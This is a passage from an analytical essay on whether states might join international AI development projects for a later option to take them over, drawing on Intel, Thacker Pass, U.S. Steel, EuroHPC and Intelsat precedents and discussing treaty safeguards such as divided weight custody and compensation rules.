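The deal also replaced some of the government's earlier claims. At closing, Intel reported that the Commerce Department had dropped the project milestones and its right to a share of the projects' cash flow above certain levels. Intel still can't use the grant money for dividends or share buybacks, and the limits on its expansion in certain foreign countries remain.

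Some terms of the Intel deal show how much bargaining power a government can have as a partner. At closing, Intel put 158.7 million of the shares into escrow, where a third party holds them until the government makes the matching payments. If the government never makes some of those payments, for whatever reason, it still gets half of the shares left in escrow for free. If it made none of them, it would get about 79 million shares, worth about $1.6 billion at $20 each.

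Intel also warned its investors that the department can change the agreement on its own to comply with new federal laws, and that no other agency or branch of government has promised to support the deal. This is a milder form of the commitment problem from the oil industry.

### A cheap stake at Thacker Pass

The mining company Lithium Americas and General Motors are developing a lithium mine at Thacker Pass in Nevada through a joint venture, with a loan from the US Department of Energy. In September 2025, the department announced that the government would receive warrants for 5% of Lithium Americas and 5% of the venture (*Department of Energy Restructures Lithium Americas Deal to Protect Taxpayers*, 2025).

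Lithium Americas' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the final terms, dated January 30, 2026. The department can buy 18.3 million of the company's shares for a cent each, about $183,000 in total, at any time in the next ten years. It can buy its interest in the venture for a similarly trivial price.

The exercise price is so low that the department would decline to buy only if the shares were practically worthless. The warrants are therefore close to ordinary ownership, and greater uncertainty about the price of lithium adds almost nothing to their value. The venture units carry no vote, so exercising the warrant for them wouldn't give the department control of the mine.

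The department also has a put on its interest in the venture. If the department uses it, General Motors can either buy the interest at a negotiated price or have it exchanged for a warrant on Lithium Americas shares. If the two sides can't agree on a price within 60 days, the exchange goes ahead. General Motors has a similar call on the department's interest, which it can use once the project is substantially complete or reaches its scheduled completion date, whichever comes first.

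The exchange formula roughly preserves the department's interest in the mine. Suppose Lithium Americas holds 60 units of the venture, General Motors holds 35 and the department holds 5. The department's 5 units would become 5/65, or 7.7%, of Lithium Americas. If Lithium Americas then held 65 units, 7.7% of the company would represent the same 5 units.

Thacker Pass is thus a joint venture partly owned by a government, but the private partner has the option to remove the government. Neither side can force the other into a bad cash sale, because either can refuse the price. A similar exchange would be harder to arrange in an AI project, unless the departing state would accept shares in another company or guaranteed use of the model instead.

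### The golden share in U.S. Steel

Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025 on the condition that the American government receive a "golden share", a single share with special powers. The law firm Cravath cites media reports that nobody can sell or transfer this share and that it brings no economic benefit. It therefore isn't a 51% stake, though Holland and Alper reported that President Trump had suggested it gave the American people one.

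The companies need the president's consent to cut or delay $14 billion of promised investment, move production or jobs abroad, or close plants before certain dates, according to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted by Holland and Alper. The president can also appoint a director, PublicSource reports. Trump holds these powers personally while he is president, and the Treasury and Commerce departments hold them under any other president. Trump wrote in a memorandum that the purpose was to oversee the company and keep its American plants running, and he chose a Commerce Department official to exercise the powers for him.

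A veto can make a takeover option more valuable, though it isn't one itself because it transfers no property. A government can seize only what is within its reach, so if a company could move its best machines abroad whenever it feared nationalization, the host's power to nationalize would be worth little. A veto over such moves lets the host keep the machines in the country. The holder can also attach conditions to its consent, for instance by asking for new investment before it allows a plant to close.

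Partners in an AI project should therefore look carefully at a host's request for a veto over moving chips or staff. The host may want the veto for ordinary security reasons, but it would also make a later takeover easier.

### Who can take over a European supercomputer

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking buys supercomputers with money from the European Union, participating states and private partners. It places each machine in a member state, where a local computing centre, called the hosting entity, runs it. This makes it the closest of the existing arrangements discussed here to a jointly owned AI data centre.

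The founding regulation of 2021, which EUR-Lex publishes, set different rules for different machines.

| Machine | EU share of purchase cost | Who owns it | When ownership can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-end | Up to 50% | The Joint Undertaking | Five years after the acceptance test, at the earliest |
| Mid-range | Up to 35% | The Joint Undertaking and national authorities | When the machine has fully depreciated |
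| Industrial | Up to 35% | The Joint Undertaking, alone or with private partners | Four years after the acceptance test, at the earliest |

The Joint Undertaking's governing board can transfer ownership of a high-end machine to the hosting entity, sell the machine to someone else or close it down. A hosting entity that takes the machine has to pay for its remaining value. It can't force a transfer, so it doesn't hold a call option. The 2024 rules for supercomputers designed for AI also allow a transfer after five years, according to a European Parliament summary.

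There is less to decide with the mid-range machines, because the Joint Undertaking has to hand over its part once the machine has depreciated. This makes the arrangement a delayed sale. In the sample contract, depreciation takes five years. If the EU's part of a machine cost €35 million, the hosting entity would pay €14 million for an exceptional transfer after three years and nothing after five.

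These rules give the host very little reason to fight over ownership, because the partners share the machine while it is most useful and the host gets it when it is old. This works because computers lose value predictably and each new one is a separate purchase. A successful AI model, however, could become more valuable over the same five years, and the know-how behind it could be worth even more.

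### Larger European facilities for AI

In January 2026, *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* added rules for "AI gigafactories", facilities large enough to develop and run very large AI models. The EU pays up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and the participating states must at least match its contribution. A consortium, which may include private companies, pays the rest.

On equipment costing €3 billion, the EU could pay €510 million. The Joint Undertaking would then own the corresponding part of the equipment for at least five years. If that part later passes to the consortium, the EU receives the part's remaining value as computing time instead of cash. The EU can also buy guaranteed computing time from the start, without any ownership. In both cases, its access depends on how much it has paid, so it can benefit from the facility without taking it over.

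A public body made up of the European Commission and the states that fund the facility must approve any change in the facility's ultimate ownership or control, and any move of critical assets outside the EU. These vetoes are much like the president's over U.S. Steel, but several governments hold them jointly. The hosting agreement also gives the Court of Justice of the European Union jurisdiction over disputes. Enforcement therefore falls to a court that the host doesn't control, whereas partners in oil projects often had no such court.

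The regulation allows the EU to give free computing time to projects that build openly available frontier models. If anyone can download the weights, a member gains nothing by secretly copying them. The only assets still worth taking over would be the computers and the people who can build the next model. But open release gives up exclusive use, so it suits only partners that don't need to keep the model from rivals.

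### Using an asset without owning it

A government may get most of what it wants by taking temporary control of an asset. Under the 2021 regulation, the Joint Undertaking's director must grant the EU direct access to its supercomputers when the EU considers this essential for its security and defence, or in an emergency. The owners keep the machine but may lose computing time when they need it most.

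The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president make companies put government orders first. A government could use a power like this to make a chipmaker supply a national AI project before a foreign partner. The government wouldn't gain ownership of the chip factory or the partner's data centre. But if the partner's share of the joint AI project was valuable mainly because it came with a promised supply of chips, losing that supply could hurt the partner almost as much as losing the share.

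Domestic law may stop a government from seizing assets outright, even in wartime. When President Truman took control of most American steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Foreign partners in an AI project couldn't rely on this ruling alone, because Congress could later authorize a seizure.

The position is more balanced when the host and the chip supplier are different countries. If an American company builds a data centre in a Gulf state, for example, that state can take the building and the chips in it, while the United States can restrict exports of new chips. The host would gain a working data centre that gradually becomes outdated, and perhaps a copy of any model running there.

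## Whether states would join an international AI project mainly for this option

Forethought's plan for an international AI project covers most of the assets and rights discussed so far, so it is worth checking for a takeover option and for attempts to contain one. The project would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Forethought defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Forethought presents the details of the plan as a best guess, and they are evidence of what a careful designer would worry about rather than of what governments want.

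### Ownership, votes and custody in Forethought's plan

The nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which mainly means countries that don't train their own frontier models. Later members could buy the remaining 23% in stages.

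Votes would follow equity, so the United States could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block any major decision, but it would need the support of at least five other founders to pass one.

The draft treaty's list of major decisions doesn't include hiring staff or buying chips, so the United States could use its ordinary majority to fill the project with American engineers and suppliers without breaking any rule. That would make a later takeover easier. This is an inference from the voting rules, and Forethought doesn't discuss it.

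The project would own the models. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them without the consent of six founders. Like the kill switches, the encryption is meant to guard against an American takeover. Forethought's list of reasons for the United States to join includes shared costs, foreign talent, a secure supply of chips and checks on concentrated power, but not a chance to take over the project later.

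The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. It leaves open what a departing member would receive and whether that member could keep using what it had learned.

### How Intelsat treated its strongest member

Forethought models its plan on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies set up in 1964 to build and own a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5% of the votes, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans.

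Those terms were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and took management of the system away from COMSAT, a private company the US government had created for the purpose. By then Intelsat was a success, and its satellites had covered every continent since 1969. The United States ended up with less control of the venture, whereas Kogut's theory would lead us to expect the strongest partner to buy more of a successful one.

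The American negotiators had expected this. They wanted a quick victory in the space race and control over early choices, especially the type of satellite, and they were willing to give up influence later in return. But Intelsat is a weak guide to what a government would do with an AI project. Armed forces had separate satellite systems, so the United States didn't need Intelsat's for its most sensitive work. Intelsat's satellites were also in orbit, where no host state could seize them.

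The European members' experience looks more like an option. They considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they joined. They received free access to Intelsat's inventions and technical data, and a promise to renegotiate later, when they expected to be stronger. In the 1980s Intelsat began to compete with regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat. This doesn't prove that the Europeans joined to compete later, or that they learned how to do so from Intelsat. But a weaker partner in an AI project could also benefit from shared technology and a later renegotiation, without seizing anything.

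### What a member received when it left Intelsat

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) let any member leave on three months' notice. A member lost its votes as soon as it gave notice and still had to contribute its share of the funding for contracts that Intelsat had already authorised. The member kept rights it had already acquired, unless Intelsat had paid it for them. Intelsat also paid the member for its share of the assets in instalments.

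The price was book value, net of debts, adjusted for unpaid returns on capital. If an AI project used the same rule and had spent $100 billion on assets, written off $60 billion of that and owed $10 billion, its book value would be $30 billion. A departing member with a 5% share would receive $1.5 billion.

If the project has succeeded and is worth $400 billion, the member would give up a share worth $20 billion by leaving, so it has no financial reason to leave. If the project has failed and is worth $10 billion, the member would receive $1.5 billion for a share worth $0.5 billion. The right to leave at book value is therefore a put option that pays only after a failure.

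However, the put's value depends on the project's income. Intelsat paid departing members out of revenue, after covering its running costs and repaying capital to the members that stayed. A failed AI project might have no revenue to pay departing members, so the put could be worthless just when a member wanted to use it.

Intelsat also gave its members little reason to want larger shares. It adjusted each member's share every year to match its use of the satellites, and the members settled the difference at book value. A member that expected to use the satellites more could start with a small share and buy more at cost. But Intelsat kept the return on capital as close as it could to market interest rates, so members benefited mainly from the service. Forethought's proposal would instead pay out profits in proportion to investment. If shares in a successful AI project were available at cost,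 they could be a great bargain.

### Projects that exist so far

As far as public reports show, no joint project by several states to develop frontier AI was operating by early December 2026. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched in Paris on December 2. The French presidency announced it as a public-private venture for "sovereign AI research" (Élysée, *Europe Launches EFAI*, 2026). Its laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

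Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the states are preparing a public consortium to pool computing time, which will be the shareholder of a non-profit laboratory. The French presidency values the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics processor time a year, equal to about 11,400 processors running continuously.

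This is a small project by the standards of Forethought's plan, which includes a forecast that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. It also offers little to take over, because the states would reserve time on public machines rather than build a data centre for each team, and shares in a non-profit laboratory bring no profits. The model weights could be worth taking, but the founders haven't yet decided who may use them. If the laboratory publishes them, as it might given its commitment to open science, no member will need to seize them.

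Other recent agreements concern rules and security. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, agreed in July to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation for cooperation and governance. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) reports that in November the United States and partners including Japan and the United Arab Emirates signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains.

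A merger of leading laboratories is still only an idea. Inc. Russia, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the large laboratories might one day combine, or work under a shared organisation, and supply models to its member states.

### What joining adds for different states

The right comparison is between what a state could take over as a member and what it could take over without joining. The table applies the earlier seizure rule to three kinds of state, so its entries are inferences.

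| Kind of state | What it could take over alone | What the project adds | What it gives up by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home of leading AI firms | Its firms' computers and model weights | Partners' money, staff and chip supply | Sole control of some of these assets |
| Host without leading firms | Any foreign-owned data centre on its territory | More hardware, and perhaps weights and trained staff | Its contribution, and some freedom to develop AI alone |
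| Neither | Little of value at the frontier | An exit right, know-how and perhaps a copy of the model | Its contribution, and some freedom to develop AI alone |

The United States already has jurisdiction over leading AI firms, though it may need Congress to authorize seizing them. Nationalization is also a current political issue there. In July 2026, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* criticized Republicans for supporting government ownership of AI companies.

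Joining Forethought's project could even weaken the American takeover option. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, half the project's data centres would be abroad, and the United States would hold only part of the encrypted weights. Suppose the American AI industry would be worth $1 trillion without the project, and the government could keep 80% of that value, or $800 billion, after nationalizing it. If the government could keep only half of the international project's value, the project would have to be worth more than $1.6 trillion for a takeover to gain it more.

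Taking shares from allies would also be riskier for the American government than taking them from Americans. Allies could respond by refusing to supply chip-making equipment, while compensation for American shareholders would mostly stay in the country. Allied money adds little reason to join, because private investors already pay for most of the American industry. An American government that mainly wanted the power to take over frontier AI would therefore do better to stay out, though it might still join for the reasons Forethought gives.

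A host without leading firms has much more to gain from seizing the project. Suppose it owns 5% of the project, would pay no compensation, and expects a $60 billion penalty for seizing it. If it could keep 30% of the project's value, it would gain by seizing once the project was worth more than $240 billion. If it could take only hardware, worth 10% of the total, the threshold would be $1.2 trillion. The value a host could take therefore depends more on whether the site has usable weights and capable staff than on the building itself.

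Such a state can also attract data centres without joining an international project. The National mentions a five-gigawatt AI campus that the United Arab Emirates and the United States plan to build in Abu Dhabi. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a program to partner with governments on global AI infrastructure* describes a programme in which OpenAI and national governments jointly pay for data centres. For a host that can make deals like these, an international project makes the takeover option more valuable only if it brings model weights or know-how that a commercial tenant would not share.

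A member that is neither a host nor a technical leader can't seize much. It can leave with its settlement, its trained staff and possibly a copy of the model, but it may not have the computers to run the copy. Several such members might do better by leaving together. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a shared investment that is profitable for every partner from a stable one, where no group of partners would do better outside it. In the paper's simulations of computing networks, partners of similar size were very likely to form a stable group. When revenues varied greatly, stability was no longer guaranteed, although the investment could still be profitable for everyone.

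### How strong the option motive could be

Some of the conditions that make firms value an option also apply to states considering an international AI project. The uncertainty is enormous, and governments may disagree about how much AI will matter. Forethought considers one scenario in which American leaders expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and another in which they think an "intelligence explosion", with AI rapidly improving itself, is a real possibility. The first stake can also be cheap, since Forethought's eight smaller founders would hold less than 2% each on average, and EFAI's members would contribute computing time on public machines.

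Chi and McGuire's model also requires that partners might later value the venture differently. Members of an AI project might do so, because a small country may want better hospitals and a share of the profits, while a large one wants a military advantage. The large country could then buy the small one's votes with money and guaranteed access to the AI model, and both would be better off.

But if the project produced a system with great military power, every member would probably value control more at the same time. A buyout option brings partners no joint gain when their valuations always move together, as in the earlier battery example. The states would therefore have little to gain from trading control, and some might refuse to sell at any price. The option to buy would then be worth little, and a member could gain control only by seizing it.

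Partners who foresee a seizure will demand payment or safeguards, or stay out, as they did in the example of the host that owned 40%. A state could still join mainly for the takeover option, but it can't get the option's full value unless its partners underestimate the danger.

The possibility that someone else will take over the project also affects the decision to join. A firm that loses its share of a venture usually suffers only a financial loss, but a rival's sole control of AGI might threaten a state's independence, which compensation wouldn't restore. Suppose that, leaving this danger aside, joining is worth $2 billion to a small state, and that it considers a rival's sole control as bad as losing $100 billion. It should join only if joining raises the chance of that outcome by less than two percentage points. A state that can't put a dollar value on the loss will care mainly about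 whether joining makes it more or less likely.

The risk of a takeover can be a reason to join the project as well as to stay out. Forethought argues that other countries should fear the United States developing AGI alone, because they could lose all influence over it. A state may join to get a vote, a kill switch or part of an encryption key that it could use to prevent a takeover. It would then ask for many of the same powers as a state planning its own takeover.

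### Access, influence and shared costs

European governments and proposals for joint projects give more ordinary reasons for cooperating, which recent events make believable. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on the AI company Anthropic because of possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and the company temporarily closed access to the model, Inc. Russia reports. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) argues that the government acted for domestic reasons and hadn't seriously considered its allies, who lost access as a side effect.

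At the Paris meeting in December, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave a similar reason for investing. She said that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). A Polish deputy minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that joining EFAI would let Poland take part in discussions about the future of European AI, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) also emphasises sovereignty and more influence over international decisions.

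Cost is enough to explain why these countries would work together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, but that together they can keep some control over their technology. Safety may be another motive, though states can pursue it without building anything. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body.

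Public statements are weak evidence that a government isn't planning a takeover, since it would be unlikely to announce such a plan. But other motives can explain every decision to join so far. States that want access, influence or shared costs would also take modest stakes in an uncertain technology, so the size of a stake is no better a guide to motive for states than it was for firms.

### Signs that would help to separate the motives

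A state's demands during negotiations would be better evidence of its motives than its decision to join, but each demand also has an innocent explanation. Partners could test that explanation by offering something that meets the innocent need without making a takeover easier. The tests below are inferences from the option theory, and nobody has yet tried them on an AI project.

| The state demands | How it would help a takeover | Innocent explanation | What its partners could offer instead |
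|---|---|---|---|
| To host data centres | Puts hardware within reach | Jobs and reliable service | Guaranteed computing time elsewhere |
| Its own copy of the weights | Lets it use the model alone | Insurance against losing access | A copy that several members must unlock |
| Places for its engineers | Lets it run the project alone | Training and national research | Training in areas useful outside the project |
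| Low exit penalties | Makes it cheap to leave after learning enough | Protection if the project fails | A penalty that applies only after a success |
| A right to buy partners' shares | Gives it a call option | Keeping out an unwanted buyer | A right of first refusal |

A state's refusal of guaranteed computing time would suggest, but not prove, that it was joining mainly for the option. After the Fable shutdown, a state might refuse simply because it no longer trusted foreign guarantees. The evidence would be stronger if a state gave up something valuable, such as a larger share of the profits, to get several of these rights at once. A state that mainly wants income or access has no obvious reason to pay for both a purchase right and enough trained staff to run everything alone.

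Under Forethought's plan, countries in good standing could receive restricted access to models and a share of the profits without joining. Members would also get votes and the ability to buy frontier chips. Joining would therefore suggest that a state wanted influence or hardware, though it might want these only for protection.

EFAI's most informative terms are still missing. Libnanews reports that the launch document doesn't specify which sites will supply the computing time or how the states will divide it. If one member asks to host most of the machines and keep unpublished weights there, its partners should ask why guaranteed access wouldn't be enough.

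### Terms that would limit a takeover

The project's founders could write several kinds of protection into their treaty, but most would make the project less flexible. A state that controls its own police and courts can break any promise if it is willing to accept the consequences, so the most useful terms are those that still work after a state decides to break them.

**Compensation at current value** removes the profit from taking the partners' money. In the example of the project worth $400 billion, a host with 52% would owe its partners $192 billion for their shares, but only $14.4 billion under Intelsat's formula. Book value may be reasonable for a member that chooses to leave, but it would be far too low a price for a takeover.

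The clause reduces flexibility because valuers may set the price too high and prevent a buyout that would have suited everyone. A host could also be unable to raise the money. The clause doesn't bind a sovereign by itself, because somebody has to collect the payment. The host could deposit money in another country in advance, but it's hard to imagine a government setting aside anything close to $192 billion. Even full compensation may not satisfy a partner that cares about who controls the system.

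**Divided custody** relies less on courts. If six of the nine founders must help to decrypt the weights, the United States can't do it alone, regardless of its own law. But four founders can then block use of the model by refusing to help, which could be dangerous in an emergency. Six founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, even though it could veto the release of the weights in a formal vote. Part of the takeover option would therefore pass from the United States, as host, to a group of its allies.

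The protection is also incomplete because the computers running the model need usable weights, and because a host with enough skilled staff could train another model. Spreading the computers across countries helps with the second problem. Centre for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposes one to five computing hubs for a European project. With five equal hubs, a host could seize only a fifth of the computing power. But the proposal also puts the talent in a single hub, whose host country might find it easier to rebuild the project alone.

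Kill switches reduce what a host would gain by seizing the project, but they create a new danger if any founder can use one alone. Suppose each of the nine founders has a 2% chance each year of stopping the project by mistake or to win a dispute. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one founder does so is about 17% a year. Requiring several founders to act together would reduce this risk, but it would also give a host more time to disconnect the switches. A government that physically controls the building might do so before announcing the takeover.

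Notice periods give the other members time to replace a departing partner's money and staff. They do very little to prevent a seizure, because a government can send in the police without giving notice. If members lose access to the weights when they give notice, a member that plans to leave will want to copy them secretly first. If members keep access until they leave, a three-month notice period gives a departing member three more months to learn. A long notice period would also delay members that had good reasons to leave, such as a serious disagreement about safety.

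Intelsat's rules show how little an organisation can do to a state that ignores its obligations. The members could vote to treat such a state as having withdrawn, which would hurt a country that needed the satellites. A host that had already taken over an AI project's computers and weights would have much less to lose from expulsion. Intelsat's agreement also provided for arbitration, but if a dispute arose after a state had left, the procedure applied only with that state's consent.

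**Staged access** gives members more technology as they contribute more and build a record of following the rules. Forethought suggests that a small group of founders could have full access while later members have less. This limits what a new member can take and gives every member something to lose by cheating. But a member with restricted access can't fully check the project's safety or make the best use of its own engineers.

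Staging the investment also needs care, because states may wait to see whether the project works before buying in. Suppose the project costs $100 billion and will be worth either $300 billion or nothing, with equal odds. A state that buys 5% at the start pays $5 billion for a share worth $7.5 billion on average, a gain of $2.5 billion. If it can wait and still buy 5% at the original cost, it pays only if the project succeeds and gains $5 billion on average. Every state would then prefer to wait, so none would pay for the first stage.

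According to Sakr and colleagues, Bourreau and others found that letting firms join a network investment after demand is known can distort the original investment. Bourreau and his co-authors propose that latecomers pay a premium for the risk they avoided. In the example, a price of $10 billion after a success would make waiting no better than joining at the start. A premium makes it harder for a state to hold a cheap option on the project, but it may keep out poorer countries that couldn't have afforded the early risk.

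Of these terms, staged access is the closest to being self-enforcing, because a host that seizes the project loses whatever its partners would have supplied next. This protects partners only as long as the host needs what they supply. AGI, on Forethought's definition, could do the work of the partners' engineers, so a host that seized it might no longer depend on foreign staff. The host would still need chips and the machines that make them, so partners that supply these would have the best protection. A partner that had contributed only money and researchers would have very little left to withhold.
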